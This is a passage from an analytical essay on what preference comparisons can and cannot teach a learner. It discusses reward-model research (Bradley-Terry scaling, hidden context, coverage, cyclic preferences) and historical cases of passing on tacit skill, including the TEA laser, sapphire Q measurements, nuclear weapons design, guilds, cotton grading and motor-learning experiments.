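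Reference items have to stay at a known level of quality, as the buyer's bowl does, and machine-written ones may not. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tried to keep the best 30% of about 1,500 answers to 378 different requests, which requires scores that are comparable across requests. From each answer's score they subtracted the average score of twelve machine-written answers to the same request. With all six of their main reward models, the selected answers were then worse, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4. This loss is large because the unadjusted scores had beaten random selection by only 0.4 to 0.5 points. The subtraction shifted selections away from the requests with the best candidates, probably because machine-written answers are also good on easy requests, so the most was subtracted where there were the most good answers to keep.

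In the same paper, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested the effect of the missing constant by training matched reward models with and without information about the average human rating of the answers to each request. The larger model trained without this information was slightly better at ranking answers to the same request, ordering 76.1% of pairs correctly against 75.3% for its counterpart. But the set of answers it chose was about 0.12 points worse overall, so a developer who checked only the ranking of pairs would have picked the wrong model.

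### Winning often and mattering a lot

Without a common scale, it is also hard to weigh an improvement in one place against a loss in another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two improvements, correcting an obvious spelling mistake and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone would choose each improvement over the original, so the Bradley–Terry model gives both about the same score difference. They prove that no algorithm can always find the most preferred model from such choices alone, because the choices don't show how much each improvement matters. Training still involves such trade-offs. When they followed 100 test examples through a run of DPO, which trains a language model directly on pairs, the average fit improved but the fit worsened for 27% of them.

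Their remedy is to ask judges how much they would pay for the improvement. They collected over 25,000 such answers, and the judges reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. That test favours the first model, which had seen the kind of answer it was predicting, but it does show that the amounts were more than noise. No money changed hands, so the amounts are only what people said they would pay. Judges also have to put a number on a feeling, which the plain choice was supposed to spare them.

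Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove a related result for unlimited, error-free comparisons. They treat post-training as learning which of a model's existing strategies to use for each request, and assume that the model can't always tell requests apart. Suppose one strategy is to double-check every calculation. On nine problems out of ten, this only makes the answer longer, and judges prefer the shorter one. On the tenth, it prevents a disastrous error. The strategy loses nine comparisons out of ten, even though it may be by far the best overall. In the worst case, the trained model's shortfall grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies. The proof shows that such cases exist for every training method, but not how common they are. Still, plenty of craft knowledge consists of precautions that look like wasted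 effort on most days.

### Counting the information

A choice between two items has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most 1 bit of information, and less if the learner could already guess the answer. When the learner is 90% sure which bowl the buyer will pick, her choice provides 0.47 bits on average. Her choices also provide less information if she is inconsistent. If she picks the better bowl only 75% of the time, each choice provides at most 0.19 bits about which bowl is better.

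There are 100! ways to rank 100 bowls (100 × 99 × 98 and so on), and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 525. A learner with no prior idea of the order therefore needs at least 525 comparisons if the buyer is perfectly consistent, or about 2,800 if the buyer is right 75% of the time on every pair.

These are small quantities of information. A computer uses 525 bits to store 66 characters of plain text, about one line of a book. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons contains at most 12.5 kilobytes of verdicts, or about 2,000 words of text. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) states the general limit that a learned reward can't contain more bits of information about the true reward than the designer supplied.

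A learner who already has the right candidates can still learn a lot from a few bits. Twenty choices are enough to single out one standard from about a million if each choice rules out half of those that remain. By contrast, fifty pairs of short-sleeved coats gave the tailor's apprentice no information about which of his three candidate standards was right.

Work on language models supports the idea that small amounts of feedback can have large effects. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with about 7 billion parameters on school mathematics problems while changing only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%, compared with 83% when the same 13 numbers were trained on worked solutions. They suggest that a worked solution contains many irrelevant details that the model can't separate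 from the relevant ones, while a reward is a sparse but clean signal. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the more general point that many tasks no short program could do well alone can be done well by a short program that uses a pretrained model.

Comparisons seem to mostly select among distinctions the learner can already represent. A few thousand comparisons can teach a model trained on a lot of text how much warmth a judge wants in a condolence note, but they are unlikely to teach the concept of warmth to a model that lacks it.

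The inference counts only the verdicts, but the learner also sees the items, and thousands of photographs of bowls might teach it new distinctions even without verdicts. The inference also assumes that earlier training has provided the relevant distinctions, which is plausible for prose but much less so for the weight of a bowl in the hand. It leaves out what a learner discovers through practice, as in the simulated backflip that researchers taught from scratch with about 900 comparisons. The 13-number experiment rewarded correct answers, which are more consistent than anyone's taste. A very large set of comparisons, used to adjust a whole network, might also build new distinctions, though slowly, because each verdict supplies at most one bit.

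### Coverage

Selection can only work on features that differ within the pairs. Suppose the buyer's score for a bowl depends on its glaze and its weight:

r = a × glaze + b × weight

The model uses only differences between scores. If the two bowls in every pair weigh the same, the weight terms cancel and b disappears from the calculation. The learner could set b to 5, 0 or −5 and predict every choice equally well. The buyer may care a lot about weight, but her choices provide no evidence of it. Similarly, if every laser had a capacitor with short leads, nobody could learn from comparing the lasers that the leads need to be short.

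Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) turn this into an error bound in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. For a score built from d known features and n comparisons, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. But the bound measures error only along combinations of features that differ within pairs. The error along any other combination can be as large as the model allows. This includes error in how much each of two features contributes to the score when they always vary together, such as weight and glaze if the heavier bowl always has the better glaze.

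The gap starts to matter when a learner makes its own bowls and picks the one it scores highest, because that bowl may be absurdly heavy. Zhu and colleagues prove that a learner that acts on its best estimates can keep falling short by a fixed amount, however much data it has. A pessimistic learner, which marks down items unlike those in the data, eliminates this shortfall as data accumulate. But it also marks down an original bowl that the buyer would have loved.

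Where comparisons don't teach a reward model a value, pretraining often supplies one. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on two families of language models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. The researchers had them score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, with "Love" at the top in one case, while those built on Llama gave more weight to words about individual achievement and freedom. The difference persisted when the researchers trained new reward models on identical preference data, and it was already present in the original language models. Few judges ever compare one-word answers to such questions, which may be why the training left the difference in place. A developer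 who thinks that a reward model reflects the judges' values may partly be seeing values it inherited from pretraining.

### Hidden context

The results so far mostly assume that the learner sees everything that affects a judge's choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analysed what happens when some of it is hidden. This hidden context can be the baker's discount from the mill, who the judge is, what the judge was asked to look for, or the judge's mood.

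Suppose many judges compare three bowls, a thin one (x), a medium one (y) and a thick one (z). Of these judges, 60% drink tea and rank the bowls x, y, z from best to worst. The other 40% eat soup and rank them y, z, x. The data don't record which judges drink tea and which eat soup. The table shows how often each bowl wins.

| Bowl | Against x | Against y | Against z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
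| x (thin) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| y (medium) | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| z (thick) | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if every pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks items by their average win rate, a voting rule called the Borda count. The learner therefore ranks the medium bowl first, the thin one second and the thick one third, although 60% of the judges prefer the thin bowl to the medium one and no judge holds that full ranking. If the developer removes the thick bowl, which no judge ranks first, the thin bowl moves into first place, beating the medium one by 60 to 40.

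Ranking the medium bowl first doesn't convey what the judges know, though it may be a sensible compromise for a shop that stocks only one. Each group had a clear standard for its own purpose, and a learner that knew the purpose of each comparison could have learned both standards.

The people who are outvoted can also have much more at stake than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that advises students on applying to college. If most of its users are well off, most will prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students, and training will make the assistant mention it less, greatly harming the few who need it. They prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. But when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every item, training generally ranks items by their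 average value, so a judge's passing moods may do little harm.

Their remedy is for the reward model to output a range of possible scores for each item instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that a hidden factor divides the judges. They tested this on a dataset in which some judges had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling the learner which was which. The visible content of the answers explained 53% of the variation in scores for the mixed data, against 89% and 77% for the two parts separately, so the method detected the mixture. They then scored each answer cautiously, near the bottom of its range. In one version of the method, this reduced the share of trick prompts for which the model preferred the harmful answer to 13%, from 25% for an ordinary reward model. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The method shows that judges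 disagree but not why, and the cautious version will also reject an answer that half the judges strongly prefer.

The scale is again arbitrary when each item has a range of scores, described by an average and a spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that doubling all the averages and all the spreads leaves every choice probability the same. It also proves that two yes-or-no questions about each item are enough to fix both quantities, for example whether the item clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and a bowl clears the low bar for 84% of judges and the high bar for 50%. If the scores follow a bell curve, their average must be 1, because half of them are above 1. Their standard deviation must also be 1, because 84% of a bell curve lies above the point one standard deviation below its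 average, and here that point is the low bar at 0. In the paper's experiments on real preference data, however, reward models or AI judges supplied the scores, and the researchers set the bars at fixed percentiles of those scores, so the bars fix the scale but don't express anyone's view of what is good enough.

### Cyclic preferences

Sometimes no ranking fits all the comparisons. Suppose three bowls cost £20, £18 and £16, and the more expensive ones have a better finish. The buyer ignores a £2 difference and chooses by finish, so she prefers the £20 bowl to the £18 one and the £18 bowl to the £16 one. But a £4 difference matters to her, so she prefers the £16 bowl to the £20 one, and her preferences form a cycle. Majority preferences in a group can also form a cycle, even when every member is consistent. If one judge ranks three bowls A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two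 of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

A single score per bowl can't represent a circle of preferences, since A would have to score higher than itself. With the three judges, the closest Bradley–Terry model gives all the bowls the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, when the true figure is 67%. The judges have a definite pattern of preferences, but fitting this model gives the same result as if they were indifferent, even with more data.

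A developer can instead train a model that takes both items together and predicts which one the judge will choose. Such a model can learn the buyer's rule about small and large price differences. But comparing every pair among 100 items takes 4,950 predictions, while a scorer needs only 100, and when the preferences form a circle there is still no best item to aim for. *RRC* (2026), a method for turning an AI judge's comparisons into rewards, compares each new answer only with a small set of reference answers and counts how many it beats. With four references, 100 answers need 400 comparisons. The counts always produce a ranking, possibly with ties, but in a circle the choice of references decides which answer comes first. For example, A ranks above C if bowl B is the only reference, but C ranks above B if A is the only reference.

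### Judges who see only part of the outcome

With hidden context, the judge knows something that the learner doesn't, but the judge may also lack information that matters. Suppose the buyer has a minute with each pair of bowls, and one glossy glaze cracks after six months of washing. The gloss adds 1.1 to a bowl's apparent quality, and the cracking takes 3 off its real quality. The buyer picks the glossy bowl over a plain one 75% of the time, and the learner correctly infers that she values the gloss at 1.1. More comparisons make the learner more certain that the glossy bowl is better by 1.1, when it is really worse by 1.9.

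The mistake grows once the learner makes its own bowls. A bowl with a crack filled with glaze looks the same to the buyer as one fired without a crack and earns the same score, so the learner will tend towards whichever is easier to make. Every mathematical guarantee about recovering her preferences can still hold, because the guarantees are about what she chooses, and she chooses by appearance.

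The obvious remedy is to let judges see more, but this takes time or extra data. If the buyer uses both bowls at home for six months, her choice will reflect the cracking, but each comparison then takes six months. A laboratory report on the glaze would be quicker. But if only the buyer has the report, her choices depend on information missing from the data, so the problem changes from partial observation to hidden context. The learner also needs the report, or at least some feature of the bowl that predicts the report's findings.

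## Historical cases of passing on craft and laboratory skill

Sociologists and historians have closely studied some cases of people teaching each other tacit skills. The learners always had more to go on than judgments of their work, but the records often show what a learner lacked and where they finally got it. We can therefore ask whether a judge who only compared finished work could have supplied what was missing.

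### The TEA laser

Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the transversely excited atmospheric-pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. The laser needs current to spread evenly through the gas, but at atmospheric pressure the current tends to collapse into an arc. The Canadians used a pulse of current too short for an arc to form. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced the design's spread to seven British laboratories.

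Harry Collins spoke to nobody who had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several people had tried. The builders who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had sent someone to work in one. Two other attempts failed because the builders tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

Scientists withheld some of the missing knowledge. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that you have done something but never enough for anyone else to do it. Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which protected their secrets because the visitors didn't know what to ask. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins remembered the journals as containing "very good information" about how to build the laser. His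 1974 paper, written much closer to the events, reports that some builders thought the early articles would have been more misleading than helpful. If the earlier account is right, a fuller article could have conveyed some of what people learned on visits.

The best-known detail of the case, which Collins also described to Physics Today, is different because nobody was hiding it. The laser has a large capacitor, which stores electric charge and releases it through a wire, or lead, to the top electrode. The laser needs a very sudden change in current, which a long lead resists because it has a high inductance. A circuit diagram doesn't show how long the lead should be. Builders who worked from the diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a long lead up to the electrode, and their lasers didn't work. Builders who had seen a working laser copied its metal frame, which kept the lead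 short by holding the capacitor close to the electrode. Collins wrote in 2010, in a passage quoted in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, that they built in short leads "without knowing why".

Thornton objects that this can't be tacit knowledge, since nobody at the time knew anything about the lead. The objection seems fair, but it makes the case more interesting for the study of feedback, because a learner who copies a whole object can acquire a feature that neither the learner nor the teacher knows to be important.

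Comparisons could have revealed the same feature, but only from certain pairs of lasers. A judge would pick the better TEA laser from each pair, which is easy because a working one could make the laboratory wall smoke. If both lasers have long leads, neither works and the judge has no basis for choosing. If both have short leads, any difference between them must come from something else. Only a pair in which one laser has long leads and the other has short leads provides evidence about lead length, and even then the short-lead laser must be right in every other respect, or it will fail too. The learner also needs photographs or measurements of the two lasers, because their circuit diagrams would look identical.

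Suppose a laser has ten details that must all be right, and a builder guesses each one correctly half the time. Only one laser in 1,024 will work, and only about one pair in 512 will contain a working laser and a failed one. Someone with a working laser can change one detail at a time and learn from ten comparisons that all ten matter. Comparisons would therefore have been an efficient way to learn about the lead, but only for people who already had a working laser, and the British builders made their visits because they could not get one to work.

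Real lasers were also less consistent than the ones in this example. One scientist told Collins that big lasers worked perhaps one day in five, unpredictably. If the days are independent, a good laser of this kind will fail five days in a row about a third of the time, so a builder could easily reject a correct change. One British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, found that it didn't work, and gave up. They had a working laser to compare with and knew that their copy had failed, but they couldn't see the difference that explained the failure.

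Verdicts were more useful for showing which details did not matter. One model of the laser had electrodes with a curved profile, and the laboratory that designed it sent others a set of equations and left them with the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make, and Collins estimates that it could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours. Another British laboratory shaped its electrodes roughly with templates and a file, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. A learner who imitates an expert tends to copy the expert's unnecessary precautions, but one working laser with banister-rail electrodes is enough to show that the electrodes do not need precise machining.

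Contact was not strictly necessary either. Collins says that a laboratory might always reinvent the laser for itself, and a British defence laboratory and a French one built the second version of the device no more than six months after the Canadians. Both groups were experienced and could presumably guess far more than half of the details correctly.

Collins tried to repeat his study with detectors of gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space, but couldn't, because physicists in the early 1970s disagreed about whether a good detector should detect anything at all. A judge comparing two detectors would have had to take a side, and a learner trained on the judge's choices would have learned which side the judge took.

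### The quality factor of sapphire

The next generation of gravitational-wave detectors needed mirrors made of a material that rings for a very long time when struck, and sapphire looked like the best candidate. Physicists describe this property with a number called the quality factor, or Q. If a crystal vibrates f times a second, the time it takes for the vibration to fall to half its original size is

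t = Q × ln 2 / (π × f)

For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported Q values of up to 400 million in sapphire at room temperature. Collins found that nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million before the summer of 1999, despite attempts at universities in the United States, Australia and Scotland. The crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so the Russian figure meant that the vibration should have taken about 37 minutes to halve, but it took less than five minutes in the best Western measurement.

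To measure Q, an experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing with an electric field and watches the vibration die away. Energy can leak into the thread, its clamp or the remaining air, and every leak makes the reading too low. Very few faults could make it too high. So when two set-ups give different readings for the same crystal, the higher reading is almost certainly more accurate, and a non-expert can identify it.

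The Western laboratories therefore already had better feedback than pairwise comparison provides. Each attempt produced a number that reliably showed whether it was better than the others, and they could make as many attempts as time allowed. They still failed for years, which strongly suggests that more feedback of this kind would not have helped them.

The Glasgow University group also did not know what to vary or how good a result was possible. They hung their crystals on steel piano wire, while the Russians used very fine Chinese silk thread, short suspensions and many small adjustments to the clamp. After several runs gave the same Q, the Glasgow physicists were tempted to conclude that they had measured the crystal, when they had measured energy leaks in the setup. Ranking their attempts would not have corrected this mistake, because a ranking shows which attempt was best but not whether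 it was good enough.

In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left behind a piece of Russian sapphire, and the Glasgow group worked on it for three weeks with 20 different suspensions without getting a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had said. The quality of the crystal was hidden context, since it limited every result and the group didn't know about it. Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece, and in mid-June, after a 90-hour week in the laboratory, the team measured a Q of over 100 million. They got a similar result with American-grown sapphire, and a member of the team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with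 no Russian present.

The leader of the Glasgow group, whom Collins calls Donald, described what Checkhov did at the apparatus. Checkhov would ask to modify something slightly, and the team would see an improvement. He would say that some change would make things worse, and when the team tried it, it did.

Like pairwise feedback, each of these remarks ranked two set-ups, apparently without a reason. But Checkhov spoke before anyone had made the change, so his remarks were predictions, which were then tested with the instrument. The team, who were present, also saw exactly what had changed between the two measurements. A judge in Moscow who received only the two finished readings could have reported only which number was higher, which the Glasgow group could already see.

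Donald's remarks were part of his answer when Collins asked how he could be so sure of a man whose results he had never reproduced. He wasn't explaining how he learned the technique. Correct predictions are good evidence that a person understands an apparatus, and they helped convince the Glasgow group that the Russian figures were real, so the group kept working through months of failure. The remarks are therefore much better evidence of how an expert earns trust than of how better-or-worse comments teach a skill.

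Donald thought patience was the most important thing they had learned. Checkhov would keep varying the set-up for days before he believed a repeated result. Collins suggests that a sentence or two would convey much of this, even though it seems like something a person can learn only by example. A paper could report, for instance, that the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven. Other lessons were simple facts about procedure. The Glasgow group had been pumping air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before every measurement, while Checkhov took about half as long and saved the best vacuum for the final run.

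The case is famous for the way Checkhov sometimes greased a thread, by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. A trace of grease reduces friction between the thread and the crystal. In Collins's account, the Russians had already published that a fatty film was needed and had suggested pork fat, and Checkhov switched freely between his skin and a method that used lard. This doesn't support the version in *Nature*'s *A little knowledge* (2014), which presents the greasing as the secret that the West had been missing.

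Judging the amount of grease is a better example of tacit knowledge, and comparisons probably could have conveyed it. With too much grease the crystal wobbles, and with too little the thread sticks and slips. One experimenter told Collins that he could "sort of tell" from the band of grease on the crystal whether there was enough, and suspected that too little grease had caused a slightly disappointing reading. The band is visible, its thickness varies from run to run, and the right thickness stays much the same. A learner would first have to be told to look at the grease, but it might then learn to recognise a good band from enough photographs ranked by an expert or by the resulting Q.

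### Nuclear weapons design

A skill that exists only in the people who practise it could disappear when they stop. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that if design work ceased and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense have been "uninvented". Anyone who wanted them again would have to redo much of the inventing.

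The longer version of the argument, in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, draws on the history of weapons programmes and on interviews with nearly fifty current or retired members of American weapons laboratories. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of the atomic bomb. Less than three years later, his laboratory at Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000. Most of the unexpected work came from practical problems such as casting explosives without cracks. The spy Klaus Fuchs then gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists still had to repeat the calculations and experiments, and they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had. Britain meant to copy the American bomb and could call on about twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, but it still needed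 five years to build one.

Weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that their work depended on judgement, a feel for what would work and for when to distrust the computer models. One had tried to write a classified textbook on weapons design but found the subject "too dynamic". New designers worked beside senior ones, who reviewed their simulations and their interpretations of test results. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained.

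A nuclear test shows clearly whether a finished design works. When Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, tested its first device in March 1953, the explosion was so weak that the tower holding the bomb was still standing afterwards. The second test, eleven days later, also failed. Livermore had chosen a novel design, so the failures don't prove that its staff lacked tacit knowledge, but they do show how little a bad result reveals about its cause. Successful tests were also hard to interpret, because most of the data combined everything that had happened during the explosion. One designer explained that several models could account for the same result. Each might be adequate in some circumstances and completely wrong in others, and nobody knew which. Even with measurements of the explosion, and not just a pass-or-fail result, the designers couldn't be sure that their understanding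 would extend to new conditions.

Designers at the laboratories also made many simpler judgments. Many of the thousands of parts in a weapon pick up small nicks and scratches, and testing or replacing every scratched part would have cost too much. The factories reported the damage to the designers, who decided whether it mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore handled about 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system.

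A collection of the reports and the decisions would have looked a lot like preference data, except that each decision was to accept or reject and so included a pass mark. A factory inspector could probably have learned from it to predict which scratches the designers would accept, but not how to design a weapon. Nor would it have shown whether the designers were right, since few of the scratched parts can have been in weapons that were ever detonated.

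MacKenzie takes several objections to the uninvention argument seriously. Some of the designers he interviewed opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had an interest in saying that testing maintained an irreplaceable skill. He replies that neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend explicit methods, denied the role of tacit knowledge. The designers had also spent their careers on compact, highly optimised weapons, in which a small error can cause failure. Simpler and heavier designs tolerate larger errors, so they may need less judgement.

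The Soviet, French and Chinese nuclear weapons programmes seem to have had little or no personal contact with people who had designed a successful bomb, yet their first tests worked. This counts against any claim that the skill can only pass from person to person, but it is compatible with MacKenzie's weaker claim that the programmes had to reinvent much of it. The time they took is hard to interpret because they also had to produce uranium or plutonium, and designing the bomb alone might have been faster.

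Later programmes could also buy machines that did what the first had done by hand. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras before 1991 and still lacked a finished design, partly because it was short of skilled people, although an Israeli air raid had also destroyed a reactor. But every programme after the first had the advantage of knowing that the task was possible, and that single fact would survive even a complete loss of skilled designers. Knowing that their own task was possible also helped the Glasgow physicists.

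The argument about uninvention also applies to stored judgements. If a laboratory kept every verdict its last experienced designers gave, their successors could use the collection to learn what those designers would have accepted among parts like the ones they saw. But if a supplier closed or a safety rule banned a material, the successors would have to judge a substitute missing from the collection. MacKenzie quotes designers who describe these changes as one reason weapons built to the same design at different times can differ.

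### Guilds and workshops

For most of history, apprenticeship was the usual way to pass on a craft. S. R. Epstein argued in "Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe" (1998) that training was the main reason craft guilds existed. An apprentice takes up a master's time and spoils materials in the early years, and makes up for this only later, so a master needs some assurance that the apprentice will stay. Guilds helped enforce this agreement. Other historians, notably Sheilagh Ogilvie, doubt that guilds were necessary for this and think they mainly protected their members from competition.

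The dispute is about who organised the training, and both sides can agree that it took place in person. David de la Croix, Matthias Doepke and Joel Mokyr built a mathematical model on that assumption in "Clans, Guilds, and Markets" (2018). In the model, the young learn a craft from the old, and an apprentice who learns from several masters can adopt the best technique among them. Institutions that let people learn outside their own family therefore produce faster progress. The paper uses this result to explain part of Europe's economic rise, since European journeymen commonly worked for more than one master after their apprenticeship. A travelling journeyman could compare methods he had watched and tried himself, which gave him much more to learn from than a pair of finished products would.

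Guilds also judged finished work. In many trades, a journeyman had to make a masterpiece to become a master, and established masters accepted or rejected it. This verdict came after years of training and was meant to check whether the candidate had the skill. A rejected candidate learned that the piece wasn't good enough, and he could use that information only because he already knew a great deal about how such pieces are made.

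*Situated Learning* (1991), by Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger, describes apprentice tailors whom Lave, an anthropologist, studied in Liberia in the 1970s. The apprentices learned the steps of making a garment roughly in reverse. They began with finishing work such as sewing on buttons and hemming cuffs, then learned to sew pieces together, and cut out the cloth last. A crooked hem is easy to redo, but a mistake in cutting wastes the cloth. By the time an apprentice cut cloth himself, he had handled many nearly finished garments and seen how the pieces fitted together. He could learn much of the tailors' standard this way without anyone judging any of the work.

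Trevor Marchand, an anthropologist who trained as an architect, worked as a labourer with a team of builders in Sana'a for *Minaret Building and Apprenticeship in Yemen* (2001), and later trained with woodworkers in London. He pays particular attention to what people communicate with their bodies while they work, such as through posture, the rhythm of a movement or the way they hand over a tool. A learner who watches a saw stroke can see it going wrong before the cut is spoiled. In the finished joint, the same fault may appear only as a small gap, which a blunt saw or a badly marked line could equally have caused.

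The apprentices in these accounts watched, copied, asked questions and received corrections, often within the same hour, and the visiting physicists did much the same. We therefore can't tell from the histories how much each channel contributed. A laboratory that succeeded after a visit got what it needed from some part of it, but Collins could not rerun the visit without the conversation or without the view of the apparatus. The laboratories that failed with written instructions show only that those instructions were inadequate. Nobody tested whether they would have done better with rankings of other people's lasers. Separating the channels requires an experiment that gives different learners different kinds of help, as in the controlled studies of stone toolmaking.

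### Cotton grades

Commodity traders came closer to relying on comparison. A written description was a poor guide for a Lancashire mill owner buying cotton from Texas, because "creamy" cotton with "a little leaf" might mean one thing in Texas and another in Liverpool. In the early twentieth century the United States Department of Agriculture began issuing boxes of cotton that represented the official grades, such as Middling and Good Middling. In the 1920s the main European cotton exchanges agreed to use the same standards. Graders, called classers, judged a bale by comparing a sample with the cotton in the boxes.

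This let people on two continents apply nearly the same standard even if they had never met. The conditions for learning from comparisons were unusually good. Grade depended on what a classer could see in the sample, mainly its colour, the bits of leaf in it and how smoothly the gin had separated the fibre from the seed. The boxes were fixed reference items, so a classer could tell whether a bale met the contract grade as well as whether it was better than another bale. Cotton yellows with age, which would gradually have changed what Middling meant, so the department regularly issued new boxes.

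Even here, new classers didn't learn by comparison alone. Each box had a grade written on it, which gives more information than a preference between two bales, and they practised alongside experienced classers who could point out a stain or a patch of leaf. The boxes also conveyed only a standard. A farmer could use them to find out that his cotton was below Middling, but he had to learn from someone else how to grow, pick or gin it better.

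The standard also left out properties that buyers cared about. Spinners needed to know the strength and fineness of the fibres, which nobody can judge by looking at a box, and two bales of the same grade could behave quite differently on the machines. The trade eventually began measuring these properties with instruments, and the Department of Agriculture now measures colour that way too. This is what Polanyi expected to happen to connoisseurship wherever somebody found a measurement to replace it.

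## Experiments on learners who receive only verdicts

Unlike historians of craft, psychologists can give one group of learners only verdicts, give other groups more help, and compare how they do. Their experiments cover hand movements, reading images and making simple objects. Few used pairwise choices. In most, the learner found out whether a single attempt or answer was right, which differs from pairwise feedback in ways that sometimes matter.

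### Verdicts and measured errors in movement

In the 1920s the psychologist Edward Thorndike had people draw lines of a given length with their eyes closed. Without feedback, they did not improve, however many lines they drew. When he told them after each line whether it was right or wrong, they improved. Thorndike concluded that repetition alone teaches very little and that learning depends on what follows each attempt.

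M. H. Trowbridge and Hulsey Cason tested this idea more carefully in "An Experimental Study of Thorndike's Theory of Learning" (1932). According to Hanover College's summary, *Motor Learning and Knowledge of Results*, blindfolded people tried to draw a three-inch line. One group got no feedback. A second heard a nonsense syllable after each line, to check whether any sound would help by keeping them alert. A third heard only "right" or "wrong", and a fourth heard the direction and size of the error in eighths of an inch. The first two groups did not improve. The third improved somewhat, and the fourth improved much more.

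Learners can therefore pick up a movement from verdicts alone, even when they can't see it and nobody has described it. They learn slowly because they can't work out from "wrong" whether to draw a longer or shorter line.

Pairwise verdicts would probably teach faster than "right" or "wrong" but slower than the exact error. Suppose a learner with a perfectly steady hand knows only that the right length is between 2 and 6 inches, and must draw a line within an eighth of an inch of it. If she hears the exact error, her second line will be right. If she hears only "right" or "wrong", each wrong line rules out at most a quarter of an inch of the range, so she may need as many as 16 lines. If she draws two lines and hears which is closer, she learns whether the right length is above or below their midpoint. With lines of 3 and 5 inches, for example, she learns whether it is above or below 4 inches.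 Each comparison can halve the range, so four are enough.

Real hands are less steady, and a blindfolded person doesn't know exactly what she drew. If she meant to make the second line longer but made it shorter, she will respond to a correct verdict by adjusting in the wrong direction. She can use comparisons of her own movements only as well as she can sense what she changed. The physicists in Glasgow didn't have this problem with Checkhov's remarks, because everyone could see which part of the apparatus he had altered. The line drawer also has only length to get right. A violinist's bow stroke has speed, pressure, angle and distance from the bridge, and a player who hears only "worse" can't tell which of them to change.

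Later research suggests that the advantage of measured errors over verdicts is less clear. Magill and Wood, in "Knowledge of Results Precision as a Learning Variable in Motor Skill Acquisition" (1986), found that people learning an arm movement did about as well with verdicts as with measured errors at first, and did better with measured errors only after further practice. A beginner's errors may be so large that knowing their exact size helps little. Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter argued in "Knowledge of Results and Motor Learning" (1984) that frequent feedback can improve performance during practice but harm it after the feedback stops, because learners come to depend on the feedback and don't develop their own sense of error.

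Verdicts and measured errors may also teach different things. In "Learning from Sensory and Reward Prediction Errors during Motor Adaptation" (2011), Izawa and Shadmehr had people reach for a target while a computer gradually shifted the apparent direction of their movements. People who learned only whether they had hit the target corrected for the shift, but their reaches varied more than those of people who saw their errors. Only the people who saw their errors also changed their estimate of where their hand had gone. In "Overcoming Motor 'Forgetting' Through Reinforcement of Learned Actions" (2012), Shmuelof and colleagues found that a correction learned from visible errors lasted longer if people went on practising with verdicts alone. Verdicts may therefore be better at helping learners retain a movement they have already found than at helping them find it.

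### Chick sexing

Commercial egg producers want to separate male chicks from female ones soon after hatching so they don't spend money feeding birds that will never lay. A professional sexer presses open the chick's vent and examines a pinhead-sized bump for about half a second. Sexers can sort 1,000 chicks an hour this way with over 98% accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that experts claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide, which is why the skill is a standard example of tacit knowledge.

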